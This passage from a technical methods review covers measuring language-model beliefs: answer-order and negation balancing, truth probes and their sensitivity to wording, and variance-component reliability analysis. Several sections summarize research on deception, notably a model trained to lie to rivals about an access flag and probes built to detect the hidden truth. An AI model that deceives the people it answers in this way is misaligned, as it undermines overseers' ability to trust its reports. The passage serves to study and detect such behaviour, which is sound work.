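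But the preference may work differently. Suppose the model puts a fixed share m of its probability on the first option regardless of content, and divides the rest according to its credence c. Then

m + (1 − m)c = 0.80 and (1 − m)c = 0.55,

so m = 0.25 and c = 0.55/0.75 = 0.733. Neither average recovers this value. Both give the first and second positions equal weight, but the share assigned without regard to content still pulls the result towards 0.50.

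To tell which description is right, a researcher needs readings of more than one proposition. For a claim with a credence of 0.95, the fixed shift in log-odds predicts readings of 0.97 and 0.91, while the fixed share predicts 0.96 and 0.71. The researcher can check whether the gap between the two orders is constant in log-odds or in probability before deciding how to combine them. The choice matters more for extreme readings. For example, the average of 0.99 and 0.80 is 0.895 if taken in probability, but 0.952 if taken in log-odds and converted back.

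If a researcher shuffles the options once for each proposition and takes a single reading, the preference for the first option raises the readings for some claims and not others, which adds random error and lowers reliability. With one fixed order, a constant shift in log-odds would preserve the ranking of the claims but make every reading too high or too low. Asking each question in both orders avoids both problems if the shift is constant.

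Averaging over answer order does not remove an error that is the same in both orders. Suppose the model also has a bias toward the word "True" that adds 0.40 to the log-odds of "True" in either position. The balanced reading of 0.689 includes this error and would be 0.60 without it. Averaging would also fail to remove the effect of a misleading phrase in the question.

### More than two options

Reversing the answer order covers every possible order of two options, but four options have 24. Researchers often use just one order and its reverse even with four options, which leaves part of a model's preference for certain letters in place. Ok and colleagues studied a method that multiplies an option's probabilities in the two orders, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Reversing the order moves the option labelled A to D and the one labelled B to C. The method therefore cancels a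 preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for A and D over B and C. In their four-option tests, about half of a typical letter preference (measured by its standard deviation) remained.

Rotating four options through every position doesn't remove every effect of order. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared answers from one order with answers from an order in a separate, reversed set. The answers differed 42 percent of the time for the smaller model and 28 percent for the larger. Averaging the four rotations within each set lowered these figures to 19 and 15 percent.

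Averaging log probabilities over the four rotations exactly cancels any fixed preference for a position. When Khan and colleagues did this with a compressed version of the smaller model, answers from the two sets still differed for 27 percent of questions, compared with 31 percent when they averaged probabilities. Something other than a fixed preference must cause the remaining differences. Perhaps an option's probability depends on which options come just before it.

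Averaging across answer orders reduced calibration error from 0.182 to 0.032 for the smaller model and from 0.240 to 0.084 for the larger, mainly because disagreement between orders lowered the models' excessive confidence. But more stable answers are not always more accurate. When Ok and colleagues combined an order with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

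### Balancing a claim with its negation

Reordering the options can't reveal a model that says "yes" to everything, because it gives the same answer in any order. An early study, *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, by Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), showed why researchers should also test negations. They asked models whether they agreed with 693 statements from psychological questionnaires, then swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", replaced these labels with "True" and "False", or reversed the meaning of the statement. When the meaning is reversed, a consistent model should give the opposite answer.

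Most of the 15 models in this comparison did fairly well when the order or labels changed. But 10 of them reversed their answer when a statement was negated only about half the time or less, which is no better than answering at random. BLOOMZ-1B1 was very consistent across labels and poor on negation, the pattern expected from a model that gives one answer to everything. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL scored at least 0.60 on all the tests. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

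Shu and colleagues reversed statements either by inserting a word such as "not" or by rephrasing them, and all the models did worse with the rephrased versions. The researchers suggest that rephrasing demands more understanding, but some of the rephrased statements may have been opposites, like "I am shy" for "I am outgoing", rather than strict negations.

If one sentence is the exact logical negation of the other, the log-odds method can also remove a preference for "yes". Suppose a model gives 0.80 to a claim and 0.35 to its negation. The second reading implies 0.65 for the claim, and averaging the log-odds of 0.80 and 0.65 gives a balanced reading of 0.73. When the options are "True" and "False", a researcher can ask about both the claim and its negation with the options in each order, which takes four readings per proposition. If the preferences add fixed amounts to the log-odds, this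 cancels a preference for a position, for a label tied to that position, and for the word "True".

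## How probe readings move with wording

A probe reads a model's activations instead of scoring its answer. The model computes those activations from the prompt, so a new wording can change the reading even when the claim is the same.

### From activations to a reading

Training a probe means finding a list of weights, θ, that separates the activations, h, of true statements from those of false ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, use two common methods. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the known labels as probable as possible. The mass-mean method takes the average activations of the true statements and subtracts the average activations of the false ones. A logistic probe then gives a new statement the reading

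σ(θ·h + b).

Here θ·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the total from log-odds into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with probe weights of 2 and 1 and b = 0. If a claim produces activations of 0.8 and −0.2, the total is 1.4 and the reading is 0.80. If a rewording changes the activations to 0.5 and −0.6, the total is 0.4 and the reading is 0.60. In general, changing the activations from h to h′ changes the log-odds by θ·(h′ − h). A rewording can therefore change the activations a lot without changing the reading, if the weighted changes cancel out.

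The reading is not necessarily a calibrated probability. If θ and b separate the training statements perfectly, multiplying both by ten fits the labels even better and pushes every reading towards 0 or 1. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to prevent this, so the penalty's strength partly determines whether a claim gets a reading of 0.80 or 0.99.

As with token probabilities, repeating the same prompt gives almost no information about how reliable a probe reading is. A more useful test is to measure how much the reading varies with the wording, the probe's training data and the layer.

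### A test for three causes

A reading can change with the wording for three reasons:

- The probe learned a surface feature of its training statements, such as their vocabulary, which the new wording doesn't share.
- The model represents the reworded claim differently, so that true and false statements are harder to separate.
- Truth coincided with another property in the training prompts, such as the answer the instructions called for, and the probe learned that property instead.

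To tell them apart, a researcher can score two probes on reworded statements that neither was trained on. One, the frozen probe, keeps the weights it learned from the original wording. The other, the retrained probe, learns new weights from reworded statements. Most studies score probes by AUROC, which they call AUC.

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The original weights still separate true from false |
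| Fails | Works | Truth is still readable, but the original weights depended on the old wording |
| Fails | Fails | Truth is harder to read from the model's activations at that layer |
| Works | Fails | The retrained probe learned a property that coincided with truth in its training data |

If only the retrained probe works, the researcher can train another probe on both wordings together. If that probe works, one set of weights can work for both wordings, and the original training didn't find it. If it fails on either wording, the model probably represents truth differently in the two.

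A coincidence in the training data can be hard to detect because the test statements often share it. If the true statements in both sets are short and the false ones are long, a probe for length will look like an excellent probe for truth. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs to test the probe on long true statements and short false ones.

### Negation, movie reviews and word counts

Early probes often failed on simple changes to their training statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, the probe that Xia and colleagues later tested for robustness. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes failed even on negated versions of their training statements. A probe could fail in this way if it had learned to associate "Belgrade" with "Danube", because both words also appear in the false statement "The Danube does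 not flow through Belgrade."

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained probes on the negated statements. These probes separated true from false as well as probes trained on the original statements did. The model's activations therefore still contained the information needed to tell true from false, but the original probes had learned weights that didn't suit negated statements.

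Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed a model of the activations that explains how this can happen. As Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) set it out in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, the activations for a statement are approximately

m + τg + τpq,

where m is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g represents truth in general, and q represents a truth signal that reverses under negation.

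Among affirmative statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(g + q), so a mass-mean probe trained on them has weights θ = 2(g + q). Among negated statements, the averages differ by 2(g − q). The probe therefore sees an average gap of

θ·2(g − q) = 4(g·g − q·q).

If g and q are equally long, this gap is zero, so the probe gives negated truths and negated falsehoods the same average reading. If q is longer, negated falsehoods get higher readings on average. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes q from the weights, leaving θ = 2g. The probe then works for both kinds of statement as long as g and q are close to perpendicular.

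Probes trained without truth labels can pick up an irrelevant feature even more easily. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the probe's readings for a pair are p⁺ and p⁻, the method minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

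The first term is small when the readings add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does every other yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could return 1 and 0 whenever the question contains the letter k, and 0 and 1 otherwise. Both terms would then be zero for every pair.

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They used movie reviews, and the probe was supposed to learn whether each review was positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, which is chance. Contrast-consistent search separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly in many of 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. In another experiment, unimportant details of the prompt also affected what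 the probes learned, and Farquhar and colleagues found no principled reason to prefer one prompt to another. These methods and models are old, but the proof about yes-or-no properties doesn't depend on the model.

Even a probe trained with the intended labels may provide little information beyond the words of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict disagreement among a model's sampled answers, and compared them with a classifier that counts the words in the question and gives less weight to common ones. At the earliest layer where the probe was informative, it did not beat the word-count classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about popular subjects, the probe had an AUC of 0.80 and the word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.84.

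Probes at later layers did better. The best layer beat the word-count baseline in all 24 combinations, though choosing the best of 21 layers on the same questions exaggerates its advantage. Ghosh and colleagues' probes predicted disagreement rather than truth, but the same baseline would be useful for a truth probe. If word counts predict the labels equally well, a high AUC is no evidence that the probe uses anything beyond vocabulary, which paraphrasing changes.

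### When the representation itself changes

Haller and colleagues ran the largest study of whether a statement's truth can still be read from a model after the statement is altered. They tested ten models from four families on four datasets, using a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True), the probability a model gives the token "correct" when asked about a statement. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated them, reversing their truth labels. For each change they trained new probes on altered statements and tested them on other altered statements, so a fall in AUC should reflect the model's activations rather than probe weights fitted to the original statements.

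On the original True-False dataset, which contains simple claims about subjects such as cities and animals, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as the statements became less typical of the text that models train on. Haller and colleagues measured how typical a statement was by its perplexity, the reciprocal of the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is higher for less typical statements. Typos, punctuation changes and Yoda's word order lowered the AUC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it more, with no measurable rise in perplexity. Negation lowered the AUC of P(True) but did not affect either kind of probe.

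Haller and colleagues compared models by fitting a line to AUC against perplexity. The table gives the slopes for the neural-network probe on True-False and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. A negative slope means AUC falls as perplexity rises.

| Model | True-False | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
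| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that truth becomes harder to read in every model, but the evidence for Gemma 3 4B is weak. They also call the slopes standardized, yet a fully standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation, so it cannot be below −1. The slopes therefore can't show how many points AUC falls for a given change.

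On MMLU, the decline for Llama 3.1 8B was about as steep for the questions it answered correctly as for the whole set, so questions the model can't answer don't fully explain the decline. But the procedure may exaggerate the loss of information. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, whose truth may be easier to read at another layer. A typo can also change the claim, for instance by turning 1969 into 1959.

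These alterations are also harsher than the rewordings in a typical belief study. The heaviest punctuation noise inserts a stray symbol every five characters. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural paraphrases would be a better test, but found them hard to generate automatically. Their results show that unusual text can make truth harder to read, but not how much a probe's readings differ between two ordinary questions about Mount Kenya.

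Long and colleagues compared models' activations when the models were told to assess statements honestly, to assess them deceptively, or just to assess them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the honest and neutral instructions produced similar activations, while the deceptive instruction caused a large shift, most sharply around layers 10 to 15. This is clear evidence that the text around a claim can change its representation. But the change in a probe's reading depends on θ·(h′ − h), so the direction of the shift matters as well as its size.

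Long and colleagues also conclude that a single set of weights predicts the model's "True" or "False" answer under all three instructions. Their evidence is that probes predicted the answer well under each instruction, but they trained separate probes for each one. Testing their conclusion would require applying one frozen probe to all three.

### A steep fall on paraphrases

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much steeper fall. The best probe for each of five models had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, whether the paraphrase replaced words, changed the sentence structure or came from back-translation. With only 106 questions per type of paraphrase, most of the AUCs on paraphrases are hard to distinguish from chance.

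But these probes distinguished between two versions of each model, not between true and false statements within one model. Zolfaghari trained one version on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers, and the probe had to tell which version had produced the activations. In a control experiment, probes could also separate two versions trained on random data unrelated to the honest and dishonest sets, with an AUC of about 0.99 or more, so probes can tell versions apart even when honesty plays no part. Zolfaghari found little overlap between this training signature and the honesty direction, but could not rule out that the signature contributed to the probes' results.

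The failure on paraphrases is also hard to reconcile with another of Zolfaghari's results. For four of the five models, the same probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 on MMLU questions, which differ from the training questions in content and phrasing. If the probes had depended on the phrasing of the training questions, they should have done badly on MMLU too. The paraphrase test may have changed something besides the wording. Zolfaghari tested only frozen probes on the paraphrases, so the result can't show whether the activations of the two versions still differed on them.

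### Truth and the prescribed answer

Sometimes a probe fails because truth coincided with something else in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a model the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1, and a user then asks for that value. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

In conversations with allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. In conversations with rivals they are always opposites, so if the probe's AUC for the true value is a, its AUC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

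Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma-2-9B model to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low AUC does not mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

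The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of separating truth from the prescribed answer. Since the prompt states the flag's value, the mixed probe may also have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a model that was instructed to deceive and had to infer the value by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only at deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying.

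The same study shows how much retraining can exaggerate the effect of a prompt. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction about deceiving rivals and trained a probe only on ally conversations using one of them. Without retraining, this probe had an AUC between 0.875 and 1.000 in rival conversations with the other 14 versions, while probes retrained for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, so ordinary validation on them could not have revealed that the original probe had an AUC of 0.986 with rivals and the retrained one 0.080.

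The training prompt seems to matter for other probes too. Jayabahu reports that Natarajan and colleagues (2026) trained about 2,000 deception probes and tested them on fixed data, and that the training prompt accounted for 70.6 percent of the variance in AUC. But keeping a probe frozen isn't always better than retraining it. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated flag to the game where the model had to infer the flag, the AUC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Researchers should report results for both frozen and retrained probes.

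### Training on varied statements

Liu and colleagues argue that narrow training data explain much of the failure to generalize. With Llama 2 7B, a logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, classified 82 percent of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54 percent of answers in eight other datasets. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which came from kinds of task not used in training. Accuracy rose to 69 percent for the logistic probe and 70 percent for the mass-mean probe. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct was 65 percent accurate.

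The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. This fits the formula for negation, where adding negated statements removes an unwanted direction from the weights, however many affirmative statements there already are. For a belief study, the training set should include several wordings of each claim, negated statements and, where possible, prompts in which the true answer differs from the expected one.

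These results support the idea that different tasks share a truth direction, but 70 percent accuracy is modest when guessing gives 50 percent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the shortfall may come from facts the model doesn't know. They tested new tasks rather than new wordings of the same claim, so their accuracy figures don't measure how much a probe's reading changes when a claim is reworded.

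### From AUC to reliability

A probe that only tracks how familiar a claim's subject is can have high reliability despite a low AUC. A probe could also separate true claims from false ones perfectly under every wording even if its readings change considerably from one wording to another. A fall in AUC therefore can't be used as a reliability coefficient, and studies that train a new probe for each wording don't measure the stability of any one probe.

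To estimate reliability, a researcher needs to save the probe's output for each proposition under every wording, training run and layer. All wordings of a test proposition must stay out of the training data, or the probe may already have learned its label. Changing the random seed is enough to vary a neural-network probe between training runs. Logistic regression normally reaches the same weights from the same data whatever the seed, so the researcher should train it on different random samples of statements.

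The invented readings below come from one layer, with two wordings and two training samples.

| Proposition | Wording A, sample 1 | Wording A, sample 2 | Wording B, sample 1 | Wording B, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Kenya is higher than Mont Blanc (true) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The Danube flows through Belgrade (true) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Bolivia has more inhabitants than Paraguay (true) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
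| Lake Baikal lies in Mongolia (false) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia (false) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In every column, every true proposition has a higher reading than every false one, so the AUC is 1. Readings from the two training samples correlate at 0.99 under both wordings, but readings from the two wordings correlate at only 0.39 for the first training sample and 0.48 for the second. If we take the average of these last two correlations, 0.43, as the reliability across wordings, the readings could correlate with a perfect criterion at no more than about √0.43 = 0.66. A real study would need far more than five propositions.

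*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) comes closer to this kind of analysis by comparing variances. It gives Qwen2-7B a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 817 TruthfulQA questions, with every answer in five versions, such as the answer alone and the answer after "To be precise". The variance was 242.80 between versions and 4,223.64 between correct and incorrect answers, so adding a short phrase hardly obscures the difference between right and wrong answers. Reliability, however, depends on the differences between individual propositions, including two true claims that the model may believe to different degrees.

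Correlations between layers need more careful interpretation, because an early layer may not yet contain the information the probe is meant to read. If a researcher chooses one layer in advance, using separate data, that layer is a fixed part of the instrument. If several layers perform equally well and the choice is arbitrary, disagreement between them counts as measurement error.

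## Estimating reliability and choosing how many wordings and samples to use

A correlation between two wordings shows how unreliable a single reading is, but not how many readings a researcher should average. That number depends on how much of the variation comes from sampling and how much from wording, because sampling one prompt many times reduces only the sampling noise. A researcher can separate the two with a reliability study, which takes several readings of the same propositions in several wordings. A small pilot before the main study is often enough.

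### Collecting the readings

The propositions should cover the range of credences expected in use, because reliability depends on how much the propositions differ. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a study of how many brands models recommend when someone repeats a question. The average of five runs had a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts. (These are corrected figures. Some results in the first version came from synthetic data, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that uses the method in a commercial product.) A belief instrument could likewise look reliable on a mixture of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, but do badly on disputed claims about history.

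Every proposition should appear in every wording. If each proposition had its own wordings, the researcher could not tell whether a wording raises the readings for all propositions or only for a few. The easiest way to cross propositions with wordings is to write templates, such as "What is the probability that …?" and "How likely is it that …?", and insert each proposition into each template.

The wordings should be a fair sample of those the researcher accepts as equivalent after the earlier checks on meaning. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, produced 500 paraphrases of each question by back-translation through two other languages, then kept the 50 that differed most from one another. Selecting for variety makes the test more demanding, but it probably overstates how much the answers would vary between paraphrases picked at random.

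Each combination of proposition and wording, called a cell, needs at least two sampled answers. With only one, the researcher can't tell whether an unusual reading comes from the wording or from chance. The researcher should ask for each answer in a fresh conversation and send the requests in random order, so that a change in the provider's service during the study doesn't affect one wording more than the others. Token probabilities have almost no sampling noise, so one reading per cell is enough. Probes trained on separately drawn samples can replace repeated answers, but the researcher should apply the same probes to every cell, and the analysis then needs extra terms for the training samples.

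### Converting probabilities to log-odds

The analysis below treats each reading as the sum of the effects of proposition, wording and sampling, and assumes the errors are about equally large for all propositions. Probabilities fit this assumption badly, because a reading near 0 or 1 has little room to move in one direction. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so researchers can first convert each reading x to ln(x/(1 − x)).

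Readings of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the researcher needs a rule for them before seeing the data. If the model answers in whole percentages, "100" could stand for anything from 99.5 percent up, so 0.995 is a reasonable replacement for 1, and 0.005 for 0. If the reading is k assenting answers out of n, adding a half to both the assenting and the remaining count gives log-odds of ln((k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5)), so ten assents out of ten become 3.04. Token probabilities rarely reach 1, but they also need a cap, because a probability of 0.999999 has log-odds of 13.8 and a few such readings could dominate the results.

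The choice of limit can greatly affect how sensitive to wording a model appears if it often answers "100". Suppose a model states 0.90 for a claim in one wording and 1 in another. The gap in log-odds is 3.10 if the researcher replaces 1 with 0.995, and 4.71 with 0.999. The researcher should repeat the analysis with a second limit and report both results if they differ much. A reliability coefficient calculated on log-odds applies only to log-odds. If the main study will use probabilities, for instance to compute squared errors, the researcher should calculate their reliability as well.

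### Separating the sources of variation

Write X(p,w,s) for the log-odds in sample s of proposition p in wording w. The model for the readings is

X(p,w,s) = μ + P(p) + W(w) + I(p,w) + S(p,w,s).

μ is the overall average. P is the distance of the proposition's true score from that average, W is the amount by which a wording raises or lowers the readings of all propositions, and I, the interaction, is the further amount by which it raises or lowers the reading of one particular proposition. S is the sampling noise. The variances of these four terms are the variance components.

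W doesn't affect the order of the propositions, since a wording that adds 0.3 to every log-odds shifts them all equally, but I can change the order, since it comes from wordings that raise some propositions and lower others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* gives an example of such an interaction, where models take the place of propositions and scaffolds take the place of wordings. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variance in outcomes. But on one set of sycophancy questions, a scaffold that splits a task among several model calls lowered Claude Opus 4.6's measured safety by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so an average over models would hide most of the effect.

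To estimate the components, the researcher computes four mean squares from N propositions, K wordings and M samples per cell.

| Mean square | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions, MS(P) | K × M × the variance of the proposition averages | Var(S) + M × Var(I) + K × M × Var(P) |
| Wordings, MS(W) | N × M × the variance of the wording averages | Var(S) + M × Var(I) + N × M × Var(W) |
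| Interaction, MS(I) | M × the sum of the squared interaction residuals, divided by (N − 1)(K − 1) | Var(S) + M × Var(I) |
| Samples, MS(S) | the average variance within a cell | Var(S) |

The interaction residual of a cell is its average, minus the average for its proposition, minus the average for its wording, plus the overall average.

The expected values contain more than one component because averages are noisy too. For example, the averages for different propositions would differ somewhat even if all the true scores were equal. Subtracting one mean square from another removes the unwanted terms:

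Var(S) = MS(S)

Var(I) = (MS(I) − MS(S)) / M

Var(W) = (MS(W) − MS(I)) / (N × M)

Var(P) = (MS(P) − MS(I)) / (K × M)

Take an invented study of stated probabilities with 50 propositions, 6 wordings and 5 samples per cell, which makes 1,500 readings. The mean squares are 32.9 for propositions, 27.9 for wordings, 2.9 for the interaction and 0.40 for samples. The components are then

Var(S) = 0.40

Var(I) = (2.9 − 0.40)/5 = 0.50

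Var(W) = (27.9 − 2.9)/250 = 0.10

Var(P) = (32.9 − 2.9)/30 = 1.00.

The square root of each figure is the typical size (one standard deviation) of that effect. A typical interaction moves a reading of 0.50 to 0.67, a typical sampling error moves it to 0.65, and a typical general effect of wording moves it to 0.58.

An estimate can be negative if the true component is close to zero. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but they should also report the original value. When refusals leave some cells with fewer samples than others, these formulas are no longer exact. Software for mixed-effects models can estimate the components instead.

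Kunievsky and Evans split variance similarly but combine W and I into one wording term. They asked five Llama and Gemma models practical questions, such as how many trucks a move would need. Each task had three versions that differed in substance, such as the number of boxes. They collected 50 answers to each of 50 wordings of each version, or 7,500 answers per task. Under their method, 50 percent of the variance in the invented study would come from the proposition, 30 percent from wording and 20 percent from sampling.

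Their results also show that answers can be unreliable even when wording accounts for little of the variance. On the question about trucks, wording accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but the answers also hardly changed with the number of boxes, and nearly all the variance was sampling noise.

### From components to coefficients

With two readings per proposition, the simplest reliability coefficient is the correlation between the first readings and the second. What it measures depends on what changed between them. Two runs of the same wording share the proposition effect and the interaction, so their expected correlation is

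(Var(P) + Var(I)) / (Var(P) + Var(I) + Var(S)) = 1.50/1.90 = 0.79.

Two different wordings share only the proposition effect, so their expected correlation is

Var(P) / (Var(P) + Var(I) + Var(S)) = 1.00/1.90 = 0.53.

W appears in neither formula because it shifts every reading taken with a given wording by the same amount. The instrument has a test-retest reliability of 0.79 and a parallel-forms reliability of 0.53. The parallel-forms reliability limits the instrument's correlation with any criterion that doesn't depend on the wording to √0.53 ≈ 0.73.

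A researcher who always uses one wording would find only the first figure. The wording raises the reading for a given proposition by the same amount every time, so its effect looks like part of the true score. More repetitions make the problem harder to see. With 20 samples per proposition, the averages for one wording would correlate at 1.50/(1.50 + 0.02) = 0.99 with a second set from the same wording, but at only 1.00/(1.00 + 0.50 + 0.02) = 0.66 with a set from another wording.

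The gap also appears in real data. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 classify texts such as tweets and party manifestos in 12 tasks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Over 30 runs of the same prompt, alpha was above 0.8 for most tasks. Across paraphrases, alpha fell quickly for several tasks, even when the paraphrases stayed close to the original prompt. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the difference between the two results is more useful than the alpha values themselves. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers who attribute psychological properties to a model to provide evidence of both kinds of reliability.

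With more than two wordings, a researcher could average the correlations between all the pairs, but the intraclass correlation uses all the readings at once. It has two forms. The consistency form ignores general shifts between wordings, and the absolute-agreement form counts them as error. For a table with one reading per cell, where MS(R) is the mean square of the residual (interaction and sampling noise together), the coefficients for a single reading are

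consistency = (MS(P) − MS(R)) / (MS(P) + (K − 1) × MS(R))

agreement = (MS(P) − MS(R)) / (MS(P) + (K − 1) × MS(R) + K × (MS(W) − MS(R))/N).

If the invented study had taken only one sample per cell, the expected mean squares would have been 6.9 for propositions, 5.9 for wordings and 0.9 for the residual. Consistency would then be 6/(6.9 + 4.5) = 0.53, the same as the correlation between two wordings, and agreement would be 6/(6.9 + 4.5 + 0.6) = 0.50.

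Consistency is the right choice for a study that ranks propositions or correlates readings with a criterion, provided all the readings use the same wordings. The researcher needs absolute agreement if the value of the reading itself matters, as when a monitoring system flags every claim above 0.50, or if different propositions get different wordings, because a wording that generally raises or lowers readings then affects the ranking too.

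Averaging K equally good readings raises the consistency coefficient from r to

K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, provide an example with human raters. Three psychology students rated how far each of about 300 questionnaire items concerns a person's inner life. The consistency of a single rating was 0.700, for which the formula predicts a consistency of 2.1/2.4 = 0.875 for the average of three, exactly the figure they report. On another question, how far an item depends on specifically human circumstances, a single rating had a consistency of only 0.158 and the average of three reached just 0.361.

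### How many wordings and how many samples

The Spearman–Brown formula has one kind of error, so it can't show whether to add wordings or samples. The generalizability coefficient treats them separately. For the average of K wordings with M samples each, it is

G = Var(P) / (Var(P) + Var(I)/K + Var(S)/(K × M)).

This is the consistency version. The version for absolute agreement adds Var(W)/K to the denominator. K and M are the numbers planned for the main study, which can differ from those in the pilot. The main benefit of estimating the components is being able to predict the reliability of untried designs.

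The table compares several designs for the invented instrument. All but the first two use 20 readings per proposition.

| Wordings | Samples of each | Correlation with a repeat in the same wordings | Correlation with a repeat in new wordings (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
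| 20 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The five designs with 20 readings are almost equally repeatable, but G rises from 0.66 to 0.96 as the same number of readings covers more wordings. With one wording, no number of samples could raise G above 1.00/1.50 = 0.67. A new wording is always at least as good as another sample of an old one, because it reduces sampling noise just as much and also averages out some of the interaction. So if new wordings take no extra work, the best design samples each one once. The pilot still needs two or more samples per cell to separate the interaction from sampling noise.

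With one sample per wording, the number of wordings needed for a target G is

K = G/(1 − G) × (Var(I) + Var(S)) / Var(P).

For a target of 0.80, this gives 4 × 0.90 = 3.6, so four wordings are enough. For a target of 0.90, it gives 9 × 0.90 = 8.1, so the researcher needs nine.

Wordings do cost something if a person has to write and check them. If a new wording costs c times as much as another sample, the most efficient number of samples per wording is about

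M = √(c × Var(S)/Var(I)).

With c = 20, this is √(20 × 0.40/0.50) = 4. Templates take much less work because one template works for every proposition, although someone should still read the resulting sentences.

Żatuchin has a similar rule for a fixed prompt: the number of runs needed for a reliability of 0.80 is four times the sampling variance divided by the variance between cells. In the invented study, the variance between propositions within one wording is 1.50, so the rule gives 4 × 0.40/1.50 = 1.07, which rounds up to two runs. Two runs would have a test-retest reliability of 0.88, but a G of only 0.59 across wordings. Żatuchin acknowledges this limit and treats variation in phrasing as outside the scope of an audit that uses one prompt.

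The rule also depends on a pilot that estimates reliability precisely. For the five versions of the gift question, five runs had a reliability of 0.27, so the rule would require about 54 runs. But the 95 percent interval for that reliability was 0 to 0.52. If it were 0.52, 19 runs would be enough, and if it were 0, no number would be. Żatuchin therefore concludes that these data can't determine how many runs are needed.

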